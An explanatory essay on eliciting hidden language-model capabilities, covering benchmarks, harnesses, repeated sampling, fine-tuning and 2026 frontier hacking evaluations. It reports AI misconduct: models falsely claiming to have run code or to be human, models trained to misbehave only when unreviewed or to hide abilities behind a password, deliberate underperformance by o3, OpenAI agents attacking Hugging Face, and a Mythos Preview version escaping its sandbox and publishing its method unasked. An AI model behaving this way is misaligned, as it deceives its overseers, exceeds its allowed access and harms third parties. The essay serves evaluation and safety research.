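GPT-4o acted as both scientist and subject. Over 5,000 rounds, it produced 1,330 tasks, from Sudoku to the interpretation of legal texts, at about ten cents each. It solved a 17-clue variant of a famous logic puzzle, and the researchers could not find that variant online. But it failed at some tasks that look trivial. When asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", it did the first two but did not replace "dog".

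People who reviewed a sample judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. For tasks with no single right answer, a language model did the marking. Its marks agreed well with human ones, with an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 means that the automatic marking accepted exactly the answers that people did. The automatic marks were slightly too generous. They also agreed less with people on very difficult tasks, which is a problem because a surprising ability is most likely to be a difficult one.

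In this method, "new" means new to the archive. Most of the 1,330 tasks are probably ones that many users had already seen GPT-4o do or fail to do, and Lu and colleagues do not count how many surprised anyone. After 5,000 rounds, about a fifth of the proposals still passed the novelty test, so the search was far from exhausted.

The results also depend on which model acts as the scientist. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, proposed tasks for GPT-4o, it produced 2,873 in the same number of rounds. Many were stranger, such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echoes. Holtzman's objection therefore still applies in part, because a scientist model can't test for what it doesn't think of either. Using several scientists helps, as the team recommends. Their experiments covered only single text exchanges, which leaves out anything a model can do over many steps with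 tools. They advise using the method alongside existing safety tests.

Another approach starts from kinds of bad behaviour and searches for prompts that produce them. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogues over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six models with public parameters, with more than 175,000 transcripts. The researchers looked for harm to users, illicit behaviour, harmful advice, misinformation and false statements by a model about its own actions. One method used access to the model's internals to evolve prompts step by step towards the behaviour, and another generated many prompts and tried them all.

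Some of the results are dangerous, including replies that encourage self-harm, while others are just strange. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked in English about a moral dilemma in a lifeboat, and Chowdhury and colleagues don't know why. That reply fits none of their categories well, so the search apparently also found behaviors it wasn't designed to look for.

Some of the behaviours appear in only 1% of replies to a given prompt. A tester who tries such a prompt ten times will miss the behaviour about 90% of the time, while an automatic search can sample hundreds of replies. But a search rewarded for finding a behaviour also finds replies that wrongly count as that behaviour because of gaps in its definition. An early version of the marking scheme, for example, counted advice to apply ice to the skin as encouraging self-harm. The team had people review the transcripts and revised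 the scheme until the automatic marks consistently matched the reviewers' marks.

WeirdChat covers replies to a single prompt, and it records what models tend to do more than what they can do. For example, DeepSeek's model was already known to be able to write Russian. But the catalogue does give others a stock of observed behaviours from which to build tests, as Holtzman and colleagues wanted. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) already uses it this way. In one of its test cases, a member of an online gaming group asks whether a teammate is a real player, and the model claims to be a person living in Singapore. The test question is whether the assistant lied.

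### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the company Scale AI released a test called Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote its questions, many at the level of advanced research. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes and accepted a question for review only if leading models had failed to answer it.

Humanity's Last Exam excluded questions that leading models had answered correctly during its development, and the best models scored below 10% at launch. The filter made low scores almost certain, as the choice of tasks had for BIG-Bench Hard, so the scores did not measure how much specialist knowledge the models had. In November 2025, Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without search or other tools.

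The exam's questions cover university subjects and have short answers that software can check. A rising score shows that models are improving at something people had already decided to measure. Lu and colleagues mention the exam as one attempt to keep tests ahead of the models, but object that repeatedly writing new questions is expensive and still misses what the question writers do not think to include.

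## How much of a model's ability a test brings out

Two teams can run the same model on the same questions and report very different scores. The result depends on how they word the prompt, which tools and memory they give the model, how many attempts they allow, and whether they train it further for the task. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score in ordinary use and its score with the best method anyone has found so far:

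$$\text{gap} = \max_{m \in M} s(m) - s(m_0)$$

Here $s(m)$ is the score with method $m$, $m_0$ is ordinary use, and $M$ is the set of methods people have tried, including ordinary use. For a fixed model and a fixed test, a new method raises the maximum if it scores higher than all the earlier ones, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The gap can still shrink, because ordinary use improves too. In 2020 users had to know to make GPT-3 write out its steps, whereas current models often do so without being asked.

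Measured scores also include some luck. If someone tries a hundred prompts on a fifty-question test and reports the best score, that score probably reflects luck as well as a good prompt, so they should test the prompt again on new questions.

### The same model in two harnesses

Changing the harness, the software that gives a model tools and memory and calls it repeatedly, can matter even more than changing the prompt. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which the player must work out the rules and the goal by making moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for OpenAI's newest flagship model, published on the same day in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses for every company's models, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed.

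In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the history when it gets long. The two famous scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so it is fairer to compare them row by row:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
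|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 81 at low effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

OpenAI had found the cause two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra are consistent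 with its finding.

Which score to use depends on the question. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it treats all companies' models alike. For finding out what Astra can do, the 99.9% is the better answer, since the features behind it are available to OpenAI's customers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement over Sol, but some of the apparent gain came from the software around the model.

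### Fifty tries at the same problem

Repeated attempts need no new software. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each try, and the tries are independent, then

$$P(\text{at least one success in } k \text{ tries}) = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that succeeds at a task 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten tries and a 92% chance in fifty. Someone who tests it once will most likely record a failure.

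This arithmetic applies to a single problem, and an average score of 5% may hide something else. If a model always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the others, it will still have solved only 5% of them after fifty tries. Testers therefore have to repeat each problem separately. Researchers call the share of problems with at least one success in $k$ tries pass@k. To estimate it for one problem, they draw a larger number of answers, $n$, count the correct ones, $c$, and calculate

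$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ answers that contain no correct answer. With 2 correct answers among 64, 76% of the possible groups of eight contain neither, so pass@8 is 24%.

A user benefits from fifty answers only if there is a way to pick out a correct one. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also one wrong answer in ten. At a 5% success rate, fifty tries yield on average 2.5 correct answers and 4.75 wrong ones that pass the check. An accepted answer is then right about a third of the time, which is better than 5% but far below the 92% chance that at least one of the fifty is correct. Taking the most common answer will also fail if the model makes the same mistake more often than it succeeds. Repetition works best where checking is easy and reliable, as when a program can be run against a thorough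 set of tests.

Extra attempts also can't replace extra steps. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking for the nationality of a film's director. A model that has to rely on a search tool needs to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality. If the harness allows only one search per attempt, more attempts won't help unless the model already knows part of the answer.

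### Erdős problems on a budget

Mathematical proofs suit repeated attempts because a program called Lean can check every step of a proof written in its formal language. In September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI released a test that uses this kind of checking, described in its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The test consists of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports that Bloom chose them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra, with a budget of $300 per problem, solved two of the 68, or 3%.

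In these official runs, a model gets one attempt per problem and 72 hours of working time. Epoch AI separately records every problem that anyone has solved since, and by 29 October the total was 17. That total can't be used as Astra's best score because it includes solutions found without AI. Measuring the gap between Astra's official score and its best would require the number of problems it has solved across all attempts, with the money spent on each. The 3% measures only how much original mathematics a model produces on its own for a fixed price. As with ARC Prize's Standard harness, the fixed conditions make models comparable but may leave much of their ability unused.

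A model's ability may sometimes go unseen only because nobody has asked it the relevant question. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes Ryan Fedasiuk's claim that two other models, Sol and Anthropic's Fable, could also prove one of Astra's ten results, the existence of nonsofic groups, in an ordinary chat window. If so, Astra was less far ahead of them than its result suggested. The claim is second-hand, though, and people who repeat a solved problem have the advantage of already knowing that it is worth the effort and which way the answer goes.

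### Gains measured in training compute

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a trivia test are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert such gains into a common unit by asking how much more training compute would have had the same effect:

1. Measure how well a model trained with compute $C$ performs without the method.
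2. Measure how well it performs with the method.
3. Estimate the compute $C'$ that a model would need to reach the second score without the method.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is $C'/C$.

If a prompt raises a model's score from 40% to 55%, and a model trained with five times the compute reaches 55% without the prompt, the prompt's gain is 5, measured as a multiple of training compute.

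Davidson and colleagues used scores from published papers instead of running experiments, and could often give only a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on several tests. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much compute to train, so on those tests the tools helped more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

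| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Chain of thought | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Second model picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |
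| Fine-tuning to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Pre-training alone improves instruction-following so slowly that matching even a moderate improvement takes an enormous amount of it. The gain of 3,900 in the last row therefore doesn't mean that InstructGPT was as good as a model trained with 3,900 times the compute. The measure also depends on the family of models and the scale of the experiment. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate, but they trust the general pattern that most methods were worth more than a fivefold increase in compute.

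The costs are the more worrying half of the table. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4. One percent of that is $500,000, and some of the fine-tuning they reviewed cost under 0.01%, which would be less than $5,000. Many organisations that can't afford to train a frontier model could therefore afford to make one better at a particular task, including a task its developer never tested.

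### Training a few dozen parameters

Fine-tuning is the strongest of these methods and the hardest to interpret, because it may teach a skill instead of exposing one. One way to tell is to train so few parameters that they couldn't store the skill. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports the results of training randomly chosen parameters while leaving the rest fixed. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. A hundred parameters stored at 16 bits each take up 200 bytes, about as much as two sentences of plain text. That is too little to hold a skill like arithmetic, so most of what the model needed must have been there already.

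It is less clear what those few parameters changed. If a model can already produce the right answers but in a format the scoring software rejects, a tiny adjustment could fix the format and raise the score a great deal. That would still be elicitation, though a fairly uninteresting kind.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure the information absorbed in training instead of the number of parameters. They record the model's loss on each training example just before it learns from that example, and subtract the loss that the finished model has on new examples:

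$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\big]$$

Suppose two models both finish training with a loss of 0.5. The first has losses of 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 during training, which exceed the final loss by a total of 2.5 + 0.5 = 3, or about 4.3 bits after division by ln 2. The second model's loss falls steadily from 3.5 to 0.5 over a thousand examples, so the total is about 1,500, or over 2,000 bits. The first model therefore needed far less information from its training examples to reach the same loss.

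*Bits That Count* supports this reading with experiments in which bringing out an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. Sometimes a single example was enough. But the model must already have some ability to bring out. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning on 29 written solutions from DeepSeek-R1 gave a 32-billion-parameter model substantial reasoning performance, while versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse.

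Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, adapted the idea to behaviours that a model is known to be capable of but rarely shows. They trained five models to misbehave, for example by leaving out obvious risks, only when the instructions implied that nobody would review the reply. Ten kinds of adversarial prompt failed to separate these models from harmless ones. The team then fine-tuned a small fraction of the parameters in both groups on 450 open examples of the bad behaviour. The models with the hidden behaviour learned it faster than the harmless ones.

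The result depends on what fraction of the parameters is trained. Kane and colleagues trained between 3% and 25% of the parameters in an adapter, a small set of weights added to a model for fine-tuning. That is far more than the few dozen parameters in the capability experiments. Below that range the models learned nothing, and with full training the harmless models learned the behaviour too. The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. An automated search by Chowdhury and colleagues had found prompts that make a Qwen model falsely claim to have run code, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. After training on 5% of the adapter, the model made the false claims 64% as strongly as after full training and did not show the other two behaviours.

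An auditor using this method doesn't need to guess the prompt that triggers a behaviour, but still has to guess the behaviour, since somebody must write the 450 examples. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

### Revealing an ability or adding one

The same doubt applies to reinforcement learning, which developers use to train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 tries before the training than after it.

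Training could raise a model's average score while reducing the number of problems it can solve. In an invented example, a model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time before training. Training makes the model much more likely to use the approach that works on A, so it solves A 90% of the time, but the approach that worked on B disappears. The average score rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 tries at each problem, the original model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only A.

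Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes models find solutions more efficiently but adds no new kinds of reasoning. In their tests, distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, did add some. They tested models with at most 32 billion parameters and leave open whether much longer reinforcement learning would change the result.

Success after many attempts is limited evidence of ability, since even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. Guessing is a particular risk on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) raise this objection and count a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. On that measure,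 a trained model beat the model it was trained from at every number of attempts up to 1,024. They used another language model to judge the reasoning and checked its reliability by hand.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the solutions to the hardest problems themselves. Among the hard problems the original model got right, it had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 in a grade-school set and 5 of 6 on the AIME, though six problems are too few to settle much. They also found the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. Guessing can therefore explain part of their result but probably not all of it.

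Wen and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument, but it supports the other side more than they suggest. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 20% of the time, and that 30% of a model's attempts are sound. The average reward is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. Sound attempts average more than that and flawed ones less, so training makes sound reasoning more common even though the reward depends only on the answer. Because the argument assumes a model that already reasons soundly some of the time, it shows how training strengthens an ability but not where a new one would come from.

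Zhai and colleagues looked for new abilities in models that use a search tool. On 100 questions that need two linked searches, the original model solved 77 at least once in 64 tries, and the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 81. The trained model gained five questions and lost one. They call this a genuine expansion, but a few questions can switch between solved and unsolved by chance. On mathematics problems, which the training had not included and which served as a control, the trained model gained three and lost three. Their comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is stronger evidence. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that a model fine-tuned on example solutions to the same training problems could not, and the fine-tuned model solved only one that it could not.

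The more recent *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found both effects. It isolated 29 problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 tries. Much of the early gain came from better formatted answers, but in a much longer run, accuracy rose from 30% to 41% even when the scoring didn't penalise bad formatting. According to the review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the current consensus is similar: training mostly sharpens what a model can already do and perhaps adds abilities close to the edge of its competence.

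For someone assessing a dangerous ability, much of this dispute is about how much data and computing power people would need to use it. Donoway and colleagues point out that if the model already has the ability, people with little of either may be able to bring it out. If someone has to teach it, the barrier is higher and easier to predict. Even a success rate of one in 256, which would frustrate an ordinary user, may be enough for an attacker who can check each attempt automatically.

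### What a failed test allows an evaluator to claim

If a model fails a task in all of 64 independent attempts, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 4.6%, because a model with that rate would fail all 64 only one time in twenty. The true rate could still be 2%, in which case 200 attempts would almost certainly include a success. The bound applies only to the prompt, tools and budget of that test, and Astra's results show that a different harness can greatly change the success rate.

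The report of a failed test should therefore describe the conditions in enough detail for readers to see what the evaluator left out. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) gives a good example in its description of tests on a separate set of unsolved problems. Epoch gives each system a Python tool, a command line and web search, and runs it four times on each problem, with up to a million tokens of output per run. It also plans separate experiments that copy techniques from recent AI discoveries in mathematics. If a system fails all four runs, Epoch can report that it didn't solve the problem under these conditions, but can't conclude that it is unable to solve it.

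To make a stronger claim that a model lacks an ability, evaluators need to try harder to bring it out, and for a dangerous ability they should include fine-tuning. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, tested elicitation methods on models they had trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and found that fine-tuning worked best. This matters because a model may also underperform on purpose, as OpenAI's o3 did in a case cited by Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. If a model still fails after skilled people have tried good prompts, a suitable harness, many attempts and some fine-tuning, an evaluator can reasonably say that the ability is probably out of reach for anyone with similar resources and today's methods.

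Methods will improve after the test, and Hofstätter and colleagues note that people have sometimes brought out abilities long after a model's release. Davidson and colleagues suggest leaving a safety buffer by introducing protective measures while a model's measured ability is still below the level considered dangerous. Nobody knows how large the buffer should be, since it has to cover methods that don't exist yet, but past gains give a rough guide. If cheap methods have often improved models as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, a developer could ask whether a model trained with five times the compute would be dangerous and, if so, protect the current one. A company that runs a model on its own servers can test it again when a new method appears and restrict access if necessary. If it publishes the parameters, it can't take them back, so it needs a larger buffer from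 the start.

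## Hacking ability in the frontier models of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable language model so far, and said it would not release the model to the public, largely because it was so good at breaking into computers. A break-in usually requires a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a program, and an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the owner has not allowed. A zero-day is a flaw that the program's maker doesn't know about. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos Preview could find zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers and write exploits for them with very little human guidance.

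*How scary is Claude Mythos?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes some of the flaws the model found. One had been in the operating system FreeBSD for 17 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that testing tools had checked millions of times. Anthropic engineers with no particular security training asked the model to look for flaws overnight and had working exploits in the morning.

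### How Anthropic found out

Early signs during training suggested that the model would have very strong general abilities. Anthropic was worried enough to hold, for the first time, a 24-hour safety review before letting its staff use an early version widely. Staff got access on 24 February. The system card attributes the discovery of the hacking ability to Anthropic's testing but gives no date, so it's unclear how long the company was unaware of it.

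The public learned of the ability on 7 April, six weeks after the staff got the model. Anthropic told the newsletter Platformer that it had briefed senior US officials beforehand (*Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*).

Anthropic's existing tests were not much use. Many were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a contestant breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 exercises in a public set called Cybench, and Mythos Preview solved each on all ten attempts. A perfect score gives only a lower limit on ability, so Anthropic began testing the model on real software.

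*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) reports that no public benchmark for exploits was hard enough when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The decision not to release the model therefore came before anyone could properly measure its ability to develop exploits. Two harder benchmarks appeared within weeks. On one of them, ExploitGym, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 of 898 tasks, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. Academic researchers led the work on ExploitGym, but Anthropic ran both models itself.

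Anthropic also tested whether models could turn known crashes in an old version of Firefox into exploits, with the browser's outer defences removed. Wiblin gives the success rates as 72% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.6. Almost all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two flaws, which it reliably picked out whichever crash it started with, so the 72% is not the share of Firefox flaws that it can exploit. Over the whole test, Mythos Preview used four flaws and Opus 4.6 used one.

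When Anthropic repeated the test without the two best flaws, another earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better than before. Anthropic read a few of the transcripts and suspects that Sonnet had recognised the two flaws as promising, failed to exploit them, and never tried the others. If so, the original test understated Sonnet's ability.

### Whether Anthropic trained the model to hack

Anthropic calls the model's strength in cybersecurity "a direct result of that broader capability", meaning its skill at understanding and changing complex software. Rathod (2026), a blogger, quotes a stronger statement from Anthropic's security testers, who call the ability "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". Rathod takes this to mean that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for this ability. That is plausible, because a programmer who can see how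 code will handle unexpected input can use that knowledge to repair the code or to attack it.

Beren (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, doubts this. He suspects that most of Mythos Preview's improvement came from explicit reinforcement learning, and that it was probably the first model to be seriously trained this way. Hacking would suit this method, since a program can check whether an exploit worked. The system card's short account of the training neither confirms this nor rules it out, because it mentions web text, private data, text written by other models and "substantial post-training" but doesn't list the tasks.

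The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also thinks the gains were narrow. Zvi quotes him in *Claude Mythos #3* as saying that the model is "tuned to particular things" and isn't even better at biology than the last one. If the hacking ability came with general improvement, the model should have improved in other areas too.

Anthropic combines scores from hundreds of benchmarks into an index that gives each model one number. It compared how fast the index rose before and after a chosen date, and the later rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on the date. This is weak evidence of a general jump in capability, because most of the benchmarks are internal to Anthropic, few are hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely, and the company names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty. Anthropic says the faster progress came from specific advances by its human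 researchers, but it keeps the details secret.

So outsiders can't tell how much hacking practice the model had. Anthropic has some incentive to say it had little, since a company looks less responsible for a dangerous ability that emerged without deliberate training. Even on Beren's account, though, Anthropic chose only what the model would practise and still had to test it to find out how good it had become.

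### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, examined Mythos Preview independently. AISI has measured models' hacking ability since 2023, at first by questioning chatbots. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

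Those tasks test one skill at a time. To test whether a model can combine skills, AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploration to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts.

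On average, the model went from completing half of the attack's steps to a little over two thirds, while the share of attacks it completed in full rose from none to 30%. The second measure rose more sharply because it is scored all or nothing, an effect that Schaeffer and colleagues described. The leap is not just an artefact of scoring here, because complete takeover is the outcome that a network's owner has most reason to worry about.

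AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in its development. It finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the first version, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* With so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good and their nine successes fell at random among the twenty attempts, the newer one would still get six or more about 18% of the time. A second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment, provides better evidence of improvement. The first version never finished it, but the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts, which shows that a test result for one version may not hold for a later version with the same name.

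Both simulations are easier than most real targets. The attacker starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but doesn't know whether it could do the same to well-defended ones. The results may, however, understate the model's ability, because it was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

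### From eight months to 4.7

AISI also tracks progress by the length of the tasks that models can do. It takes a set of separate hacking tasks, estimates how long each would take a human expert, and works out the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. If it doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it is

$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/d},$$

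where $H_0$ is the length at the start. In November 2025 AISI estimated $d$ at eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Over a year, the first rate turns 16 minutes into 45 and the second turns them into 94.

Then AISI tested Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both were substantially above either trend. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt. Even at the faster rate, growing from 16 minutes to eight hours would take about 23 months, but Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.5 only about six months earlier. This comparison is rough, because Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the trend when it came out.

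AISI treats these numbers with caution, since it timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks are long enough to help much in measuring the newest models, and none takes more than 12 hours. The 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of the earlier models is left out, so the trend before Mythos Preview seems fairly solid. Two models are too few to show whether a faster trend has begun.

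AISI limited the models to a simple harness and 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of what it allowed in the simulated networks. Without the token cap, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a task length for them.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the announcement "very much a PR play" and complains that reporters were repeating Anthropic's talking points. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compares such scepticism with the public evidence and reaches one conclusion about exploiting flaws and another about finding them.

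Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into an index of models' ability to exploit vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the linear trend of earlier models since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had found the two models equally good, partly because they used results from an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on older tests.

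The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first. Among 21 notable organisations, publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the programme included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending.

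Two cases suggest that other AI systems could have found flaws like those Mythos Preview found. The start-up AISLE claims that even some small, openly available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic credited to Mythos Preview, although a flaw may be easier to recognise when somebody already knows it's there. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Other AI tools had reportedly searched curl before, and its lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was more advanced at finding problems than those tools.

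Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage is more that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. So part of what looked like a new ability in April 2026 was probably an older one that nobody had paid to use on this scale.

### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI rates the hacking ability of its models under internal rules called the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the highest level, Critical, if it can use suitable tools and access to discover zero-days in many well-defended systems and write exploits for them without step-by-step human guidance. Earlier OpenAI models had reached only the next level down, High.

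On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had run the relevant evaluations over the previous few days and reached this conclusion the night before. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the first model to meet the definition of Critical.

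For those 25 days, OpenAI could not classify the model's ability, even though it had built the model and written the definition. Ruling the level out would have meant proving that the model lacked an ability, which is much harder than showing that it has one. OpenAI warned the public without waiting for confirmation, which makes sense if wrongly assuming that the ability is absent would do much more harm than a false alarm.

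The final classification also affected ordinary customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted the most powerful hacking tools. OpenAI also warned that its safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

In July OpenAI had also been late to learn what its models were doing. Some of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, it established only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public. Tarre notes in *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (2026) that Astra was not involved. OpenAI already rated earlier models High, so the July delay concerned their conduct more than their ability. In *Pacing model development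 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI named both the attack and the evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening its safeguards during training.

An early version of Mythos Preview had caused a smaller surprise during a test in which a simulated user told it to try to escape from a sealed environment. Wiblin recounts that the model emailed an Anthropic researcher, though it was not supposed to have internet access. It had escaped as instructed, but it had also published details of its method on several obscure websites without being asked.

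### Kind, degree or date

Probably few people in the field were surprised that a language model learned to hack, since companies had trained models to program for years and hacking is largely applied programming. When Dario Amodei warned in 2023 that developers can miss a model's abilities, he used cyberattacks as his example. In a post that cites test results from November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was already planning as though each new model could reach High cybersecurity capability. Amodei and OpenAI knew to look for this ability, unlike the OpenAI staff who learned from a tweet that GPT-3 could build websites.

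People had foreseen this kind of ability, but not how good the models would become or how soon. AISI was measuring this skill with a fitted trend, and had just revised the trend upwards when two models exceeded it. Wiblin thinks that people had expected a revolution in computer security to take years, and that it came within a few months.

On a rising trend, a model that is better than expected is also earlier than expected, so the degree and date of a surprise are hard to separate. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend in April 2026. Extending that trend would therefore have put a model this good at writing exploits in about November, with an interval from July 2026 to May 2027. By this measure, the surprise was fairly modest and mainly about timing. It was larger for anyone who judged by complete attacks, because earlier models had completed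 none, and that record didn't show how close they were to succeeding.

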